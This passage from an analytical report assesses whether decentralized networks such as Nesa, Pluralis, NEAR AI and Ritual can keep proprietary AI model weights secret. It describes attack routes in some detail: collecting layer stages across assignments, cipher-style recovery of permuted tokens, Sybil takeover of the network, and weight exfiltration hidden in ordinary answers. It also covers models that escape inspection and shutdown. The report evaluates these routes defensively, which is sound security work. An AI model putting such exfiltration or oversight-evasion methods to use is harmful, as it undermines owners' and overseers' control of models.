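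In the Llama demonstration, by contrast, users can download the tokenizer, but the weights stay on Nesa's own server. They are private because Nesa doesn't give them to strangers, not because of the disguise.

Nesa also says that users control their own keys. If each user had a different numbering, the network would need separate embedding and output tables for each user. In the 80-layer Llama-sized model, these tables take up 4.2 gigabytes. If the middle layers were the same for all users, a thief could combine them with the tables for the thief's own account. If every layer were disguised differently for each user, parts collected from different users' models wouldn't fit together, but the network would have to prepare and store a separate copy of the whole model for each user.

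The thief might not need an account. With the complete disguised model, they could generate as much scrambled text as they liked and look for patterns, such as which words are common and which usually follow others. People solve substitution ciphers, in which each letter stands for another, the same way. This attack is deduced from the design, and apparently nobody has published a test of it on Nesa's system.

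Nesa argues that guessing the numbering is infeasible because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens has 128,000! possible orders, or about 10 to the power 598,000. But a large number of keys doesn't make a cipher secure. A substitution cipher on the 26-letter alphabet has about 4 × 10²⁶ keys, too many to try one by one, yet people solve such ciphers as newspaper puzzles.

### Nesa's security analysis leaves out the weights

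Buban and colleagues consider an attacker who intercepts scrambled questions and answers. The attacker can try every possible numbering of the tokens, sample some numberings at random, or start with a guess and swap pairs of tokens, keeping each swap that makes the result look more plausible. The attacker can judge plausibility using word frequencies, grammar or another language model.

The analysis assumes an attacker without the disguised weights, but an operator on Nesa's network has them, because the design sends the disguised model to untrusted servers. The analysis therefore leaves out the most important evidence available to the most likely attacker.

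*Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)* (2026) presents AloePri, a similar system that also scrambles token numbers. Its tests include attackers who know the disguised weights and use them to work out the tokens. One attack combines weights from different layers to give each token a fingerprint that the disguise doesn't change. AloePri adds noise to the weights partly to make these fingerprints harder to match.

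*Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) describes another kind of fingerprint. If a server processes each token on its own, the token produces a characteristic number in the attention calculation. With enough observations, the server could match these numbers to the tokens of a public model, much as one would solve a substitution cipher.

The same research found that private fine-tuning makes it harder to match disguised weights to the public originals. Of the two matching methods tested, one quickly stopped working as fine-tuning increased, and the other eventually did little better than guessing. These attacks would probably be least useful against a proprietary model trained from scratch, because there is no public version to compare it with, but a thief who gets the tokenizer as a customer doesn't need them.

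### Splitting the prompt between two servers

Nesa's *Scalable Private Inference with HSS-EE* describes an extension that uses secret sharing. The user's machine converts the text to vectors, disguises them and splits them into two random-looking shares, one for each of two servers. According to Nesa, neither server can reconstruct the input unless they collude.

The extension secret-shares the input but not the weights, though its name could suggest both. Both servers run the same disguised model, each on its own share of the input. This protects the weights less than using one server, because two operators hold the model instead of one, and either can copy it without colluding with the other.

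As in Petals, users also receive the embedding table, which they need to convert text to vectors.

The system is probably fast partly because its servers can read the weights, so they can multiply their shares by them without exchanging messages. Nesa reports that producing one token with Llama 2 7B takes 0.7 to 0.85 seconds, far less than PUMA needed when it hid the weights from every party.

### How Nesa's methods changed between 2024 and 2026

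In 2024, Zhang and colleagues proposed using enclaves to keep operators from seeing users' data and private model parameters. No other method in their paper directly addresses a model owner's worry about the operator. They noted that only high-end GPUs offered this protection, so most of their enclaves would use ordinary processors, which are much slower at running large models.

In its later documents, Nesa rejects enclaves as a complete solution. *Why Privacy Matters in Decentralized AI* lists reasons including the need to trust the chip maker, side-channel attacks and the small amount of protected memory. In the code repository for Equivariant Encryption, Nesa says that enclaves give administrators full back-door access to data.

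Nesa's memory argument is out of date because the limit it gives, 128 to 512 megabytes, applied to older enclaves but not to current servers. Its worry about trusting hardware is better founded, given the recent attacks on server enclaves. But the alternative Nesa now presents, Equivariant Encryption and its two-server extension, protects prompts while leaving operators with usable weights. If Nesa replaces enclaves with these methods, it will lose its only protection for private parameters that doesn't depend on operators failing to collect those parameters.

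It isn't clear how far this change has gone. Nesa's technology page still describes miners working on enclave hardware. *Why Decentralized AI Has Not Worked (Yet)* credits the network's privacy first to Equivariant Encryption and its extension, and at the end to Sequential Vector Encryption and split learning. By May 2026, Nesa's *Background and Exploratory Notes* included the page on splitting models by layer, although the introduction still presents splitting as part of the normal process. A notice in Nesa's *Software/algorithm Side* warns that the company is still evaluating some of its encryption and split-learning methods and may replace or drop them.

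Independent evidence is scarce. Nesa lists two workshop papers from 2024 on splitting and security, a 2025 conference paper on speed, and the preprint on Equivariant Encryption. Nesa has also run a contest, "Hack EE", that invites people to break the method, but no results appear to be public. A contest would be more informative if entrants received the disguised weights, as operators do.

The closest outside tests are the attacks on shuffled activations described in the previous section. *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* attributes their success partly to flaws in earlier "proofs" of security. But these attacks target prompts, not weights, and apparently none of them tested Nesa's system directly.

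Thomas and colleagues propose a different defense, Cascade, which gives each party only some of the prompt's tokens. That may protect prompts, but each party still needs the model's weights to process its tokens.

### Pluralis

Pluralis tries to protect the weights themselves, but its experiments don't meet Long's 2024 standard that extracting a model should take more computing than training it. The retraining attack on a small Llama model took 60% to 80% of the computing needed to train a new one to the same modest level. This is well above the 10% that Long and colleagues now consider sufficient.

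Attacks that calculate the bridge matrices would take fewer resources but remain untested, so sixty percent can't be treated as the minimum an attack would require. The evidence supports only the claim that retraining mismatched layers takes substantial resources in a small simulated network.

Pluralis hasn't shown the transforms working in a public training run. Its 8.6-billion-parameter run couldn't have used them as published, and the company didn't announce that its September run was testing them.

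In the 8.6-billion-parameter run, each contributor therefore held a stage in readable form. With seven stages, a contributor assigned to stages at random would need about 18 assignments on average to receive all of them. Stages copied weeks apart might not have worked well together because the model was still training, but the mismatch would have been smaller for stages copied near the end.

Pluralis itself may have been able to assemble the model, because its machines stored the copies of stages that new contributors started from. If they stored all seven stages, the company had access to a complete set of weights. In that case, the run didn't demonstrate a model that nobody holds in full, though such access isn't a security failure in a public test that Pluralis organized.

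### NEAR AI and Ritual

NEAR AI directly promises to protect weights. It plans to encrypt them and release the key only inside an enclave, a design that supports the promise as long as the hardware works. Researchers haven't reported stealing a model from NEAR AI, but they have forged the kind of attestation report it relies on. The weights are therefore much safer on machines in guarded data centers than on machines in strangers' homes.

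Ritual has announced an integration with Nillion that uses secure multiparty computation. In an unusually careful claim, Ritual says the method makes it difficult to reconstruct the original model "aside from collusion." The owner of a proprietary model could then let others run it without supplying all the hardware or trusting one outside company with the weights.

In theory, splitting a model can protect its weights if the owner secret-shares them among independent operators, but independence is hard to establish on an open network. Secure multiparty computation is also still very slow for large models.

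### Networks without secret weights

Many networks have no reason to protect weights because they serve models that anyone can download. Petals was designed for such models. Like Petals, Gradient's Parallax splits models by layer, in its case to make good use of scattered GPUs. VeriLLM checks that operators compute correctly. Neither Parallax nor VeriLLM is designed to stop an operator from copying the layers it holds.

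Gonka also mainly serves open models, as does Chutes, one of the largest inference services on Bittensor. Prime Intellect publishes the weights of its INTELLECT models. An operator who copies any of these models gets nothing they couldn't download for free. Telegram's Cocoon runs models inside Intel enclaves, mainly to hide users' requests from GPU owners. Cocoon's protection of a proprietary model would have the same strengths and weaknesses as NEAR AI's.

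It would be unfair to fault these networks for exposing weights that are already public. But a network that serves open models reliably, or can prove that its answers are correct, is not necessarily ready for secret models.

In the table, "partly supported" means that the claim holds only under conditions that an open network may not meet.

| Project and method | Claim about weights | Design | What a node holds | Verdict |
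|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nesa, splitting by layer | No node sees the full model | Runs of consecutive layers, which the network reassigns | Readable layers | Partly supported: true of one assignment, but not of an operator who collects several |
| Nesa, Equivariant Encryption | Parameters stay encrypted | A disguise applied once, before distribution | Disguised weights that work without decryption | Unsupported |
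| Nesa, two-server extension | No separate claim | The user's input is split into two shares | The same disguised model on both servers | Not claimed |
| Nesa, enclaves (2024) | Operators can't read private parameters | The model runs in sealed hardware | Weights inside the enclave | Partly supported: depends on the hardware and who has physical access |
| Nesa, private models | Nobody else can see or use the model | Depends on the method; encryption is optional | Between some layers and the whole model | Unsupported as a general promise |
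| Pluralis, 2024 standard | Extraction takes more computing than training | Stages with changing transforms | One stage in readable form | Unsupported: its own attack took 60% to 80% |
| Pluralis, current threshold | Extraction takes more than a tenth of the computing for training | The same | The same | Partly supported: true of the retraining attack, but cheaper attacks remain untested |
| NEAR AI | Operators can't read the model | Encrypted weights that open only in an enclave | The complete model in sealed hardware | Partly supported: physical attacks can defeat the checks |
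| Ritual and Nillion | The model is hard to reconstruct without collusion | Secure multiparty computation | Shares, if the owner secret-shares the weights | Partly supported: needs independent operators and is slow for large models |
| Gradient (Parallax and VeriLLM) | None | Splitting by layer; checks on the computation | Readable weights | Not claimed |
| Petals | None | Splitting by layer | Readable layers of public models | Not claimed |
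| Open models on Gonka, Chutes and Prime Intellect | None, since the weights are public | Varies | Public weights | Not claimed |

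## Whether such networks could host a frontier laboratory's weights

A frontier laboratory is a company that trains the most capable models. To put its weights on a decentralized network, it would need them protected from well-funded and state-backed thieves for as long as the model is valuable. The network would also have to run the model at a usable speed and let the laboratory inspect, update and withdraw it.

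### How strong the protection would have to be

The US research organization RAND interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which defines five security levels based on which attackers a system can probably stop.

| Level | Attackers | Some of the measures for weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Sensitive data stay inside the organization |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers in guarded data centers; the owner monitors all copies |
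| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few people have access, through software that makes copying harder |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Confidential computing (sealed hardware); hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone |

RAND offers these measures as benchmarks, so a network could in principle reach a level by other means if it stopped the attackers that level covers. Ordinary splitting probably fails at level 2, because a thief could collect every stage of the 50-stage model described earlier for about $900. Level 3 attackers include insiders, and every operator on an open network is an insider.

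Google changed its security commitments in April 2026, when it published a new version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). According to the analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the new version raised the security level for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's level 2 plus protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. The previous version reserved level 4 for models that could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*.

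Anthropic, which makes Claude, originally committed to stricter safeguards against theft once a model crossed certain capability thresholds. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* includes risk reports and a roadmap that lists preventing the theft of its models as a priority. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organization GovAI worried that other companies would use this year's rewrite of the policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

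In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, security specialists Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) draft security level 5 requirements for the most dangerous models. They assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. They would keep the weights in isolated zones, each inside a single facility, and physically limit how much data can leave. Larger transfers would travel on encrypted disks. They acknowledge that this might make training across several locations infeasible. An open network, by contrast, sends parts of the model over the internet to each new operator.

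Their main concern is a laboratory that is close to automating its own research, where a model's value comes increasingly from internal use. A laboratory might accept weaker protection for a less capable model that it sells to customers.

The architecture may be secret too. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the security levels to the methods and design knowledge behind AI systems, some of which a person could pass on in a brief conversation. An operator that never obtains the missing layers can still learn from its own stage how the laboratory designs them.

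### How long and how fast

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, studied an attacker who has taken over a server and hides pieces of the weights in ordinary answers. Their defense compares each answer with what the model should have produced, which leaves the attacker little room to hide data. They estimate that this lengthens the theft of a one-terabyte model from about one day to more than 200, by which time the stolen weights may be worthless because the laboratory has replaced the model.

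A split network gives its operators the weights, so they don't have to smuggle anything out. In the 50-stage example, one rented machine had a 99% chance of collecting the whole model within 850 hours (35 days) of service. Waiting for places to open would add to this time, but many commercial models stay valuable for more than a few months. A dangerous capability could matter for even longer, since an old model doesn't become harmless when a better one appears.

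Speed also limits what a laboratory could host. Long and colleagues cite up to 6 tokens per second for a 70-billion-parameter model on Petals. A one-terabyte model would need at least 42 GPUs with 24 gigabytes each. If each GPU belonged to a different operator and messages took 50 milliseconds between them, network delay alone would add about 2.1 seconds per token. With 80-gigabyte GPUs, 13 operators would be enough, and the delay would fall to about 0.65 seconds. That might be fast enough for overnight document processing, but an assistant that writes thousands of tokens before answering would be very slow. Secure multiparty computation would be slower still, at a projected minutes to hours per token even for a 70-billion-parameter model.

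### If nobody can assemble the model

Long and colleagues would support hosting valuable models once no participant can extract them. Their approach has an advantage over a data center, where one corrupt administrator may be able to reach every weight. RAND's list of threats includes bribery, extortion and armed break-ins. If each operator holds a fiftieth of the model, a thief has to repeat such attacks many times.

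The argument depends on the attacker controlling only a small part of the network, which is a reasonable assumption for an individual but much less reasonable for a state.

Take the earlier network of 1,000 machines competing for 500 places. If an attacker adds another 1,000 machines, it controls half of them. With ten copies of each of the 50 stages and random assignment, the chance of holding every stage in the same round is:

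[1 − (1 − 0.5)¹⁰]⁵⁰ ≈ 95%

Changing the transforms wouldn't help, since the stolen stages were all copied at the same moment and already fit together. Running 1,000 machines for a year at $2 an hour each would cost $17.5 million, less than 2% of the budget that Thiergart and colleagues assume. The network could slow the attack by making newcomers wait, but this wouldn't stop a patient state.

A much larger network would be harder to take over. Matching 100,000 honest machines for a year would cost about $1.75 billion. But an attacker might not need half the network, and the machines would earn money while the attacker waited.

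Secret sharing has a similar weakness, since a state could run enough supposedly independent operators to recover the weights.

### Whether a deposit can deter theft

Suppose *D* is an operator's stake, or deposit, *q* the chance that the network proves a theft while it still holds the money, and *G* what the thief gains. Ignoring other punishments, the deposit deters a thief who cares only about money if:

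*qD* > *G*

RAND cites a training cost of nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who sold a copy of such a model for 1% of that would make $2 million, or 200 times the $10,000 deposit in the earlier example. The theft would be profitable even if the thief were certain to lose the deposit. If the network could prove only one theft in 100, the deposit would have to exceed $200 million to make theft unprofitable.

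Large deposits would also drive out honest operators. Even if theft were always detected, each of the 500 operators would have to deposit $2 million to match the thief's gain, or $1 billion in total. At 5% interest, that would cost them $50 million a year, which they would have to recover from customers. Asking each operator for only a fiftieth of the $2 million wouldn't work, because a thief could collect the stages one at a time and reuse the same deposit.

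The chance of proving a theft is also probably close to zero, because checks on an operator's answers can't show whether the operator has copied the weights. SecurityWeek notes that thieves could misuse stolen weights without anyone knowing.

An owner could give each operator a slightly different version of the weights, so that a leaked copy would point to its source. That might expose a thief who published the model, but not one who used it privately. The evidence might also take years to appear, since RAND found that most advanced, persistent intrusions go undiscovered for that long. The network would therefore have to hold operators' deposits for years after they left. Seizing deposits on suspicion alone would put every honest operator's money at risk.

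A state might treat the lost deposit as a cost of the operation. Stake still helps discourage wrong answers, but a laboratory can't count on it to keep weights secret.

### Inspecting the model and switching it off

Protecting the weights from operators can also keep them from people with good reasons to examine them. Long and colleagues warn that their method prevents anyone from inspecting or disabling the weights. It could therefore block safety evaluations, including checks for unwanted patterns in the activations. They also warn that people could use it to run harmful services without fear of a takedown or forensic investigation.

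They suggest that a diverse group of participants monitor the model's behavior and enforce rules on its use. The network would also keep evaluating the model and log the results so that outsiders could check them. These evaluations could show that a model often gives dangerous answers, but would be less useful for finding hidden behavior that appears only in rare circumstances. Researchers might find such behavior more easily if they could examine the weights and activations.

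Monitoring also does not give anyone the power to act. The participants who would have to stop a harmful model earn money from running it. Even if most of them are honest, in the sense that they compute correctly, they might still vote to keep running the model.

A laboratory that trained its model privately would be in a better position than the network Long imagines, because it could keep a complete copy and run safety tests on it. It would still have to check that the hosting network was serving the same version, for example by comparing answers to secret test prompts.

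The laboratory could keep an off switch by running an essential part of the model on its own machine. In a mixture-of-experts model, this part could be attention and routing. The network couldn't answer requests without it, so the laboratory could refuse requests or require operators to install an update. But the service could then no longer keep running without the laboratory.

A laboratory cannot shut down a complete stolen copy of its model. Google DeepMind (2025) points out that someone with access to the weights can remove most safeguards. If the laboratory fixed a dangerous flaw on its own service, the thief could keep running the old version.

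### How secret weights already leave the laboratory

Laboratories already run closed models on machines they don't own. The operators are usually large companies or government bodies, and the laboratory knows who they are.

| Arrangement | Example | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud partner | Anthropic's Claude on Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI | Contracts, guarded data centers and limits on staff access |
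| Customer's own data center | Google's Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud, announced for customers' sites in April 2025 | Managed hardware and Nvidia's confidential mode |
| Isolated government cloud | GPT-4 on a Microsoft cloud for US intelligence agencies, announced in May 2024 | No internet connection, guarded sites and vetted users |
| Government laboratory | An OpenAI reasoning model for the Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos, announced in January 2025 | A guarded nuclear-weapons laboratory with vetted staff |

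Confidential virtual machines can protect weights in several of these settings. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how a model owner could use them at a cloud company, at a smaller provider close to users, or on a customer's premises without revealing the model to the host. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer some of the necessary tools. Amazon's Nitro System is meant to prevent Amazon's own staff from accessing customers' data, and an outside firm has checked its design.

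The owner's main decision is where to keep the decryption key. The easiest place is the cloud company's key service, but someone who takes over the owner's administrator account could change the access rules and decrypt everything. A key server on the owner's premises avoids that risk, though the owner has to build it securely and connect it to the cloud. The owner can also create and keep the key inside the enclave, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic say RAND's levels 4 and 5 effectively require.

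A key server also gives the owner some control after sending out the weights. It can log every decryption and stay offline except when a machine needs to load the model. To withdraw the model, the owner can refuse new requests for the key. But a machine already running the model has the weights in memory, so the approved software would also have to shut down unless the owner regularly renewed its permission.

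These arrangements suggest that such a network could host a frontier laboratory's weights if the hardware is attested and the operators are vetted. A laboratory could approve 20 professional data centers, for example, and get useful extra capacity. It could audit or sue these known companies, none of which would need to read the weights.

A laboratory could also divide the model among the enclaves. If eight operators each held an eighth of the model and each had an independent 1% chance of breaking its enclave, the chance that all eight would succeed would be 1 in 10¹⁶. The chances aren't independent if all the operators use the same kind of processor, because one attack could work on all eight enclaves. Splitting would help most against a corrupt employee at a single site.

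This still wouldn't reach level 5. RAND recommends enclaves that resist physical attacks, but Thiergart and colleagues note that makers of commercial AI chips exclude such attacks from their security promises. They add that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the main processor's enclave for part of their protection, and researchers have broken such enclaves with cheap equipment. Thiergart and colleagues want chips that can protect their own memory, but say these features take years to develop.

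In all of these arrangements, having a suitable machine isn't enough to become an operator. The descriptions of Nesa, Pluralis, NEAR AI, Ritual, Gonka and Chutes above don't mention a frontier laboratory placing closed weights on a network with open membership. A laboratory could still have done so by late 2026, either on another network or in a private trial.

### The case for open weights only

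The simplest solution is to use these networks only for models that anyone can download. RAND says securing particular copies of a model has no value once its weights are public, so it wouldn't matter if an operator collected every layer.

If the weights were public, the designers could concentrate on making the network fast, its answers correct and users' prompts private. They could give a fast operator many consecutive layers, let new operators start from saved copies, and keep spare copies wherever they were useful. Outside researchers could examine the full model, but nobody could withdraw it once people had downloaded it.

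This doesn't solve the problem that led Long to propose secret weights, which is how to repay the people who fund the training. It matters less when a company or public body has already paid for the training and released the weights.

RAND recommends that laboratories decide whether to publish a model based on whether its risks justify controlling access. The fact that volunteers could host a closed model if it were published is not enough reason to publish it. A laboratory might reasonably publish an older model with modest capabilities and put it on an open network, while keeping a newer one in guarded data centers.
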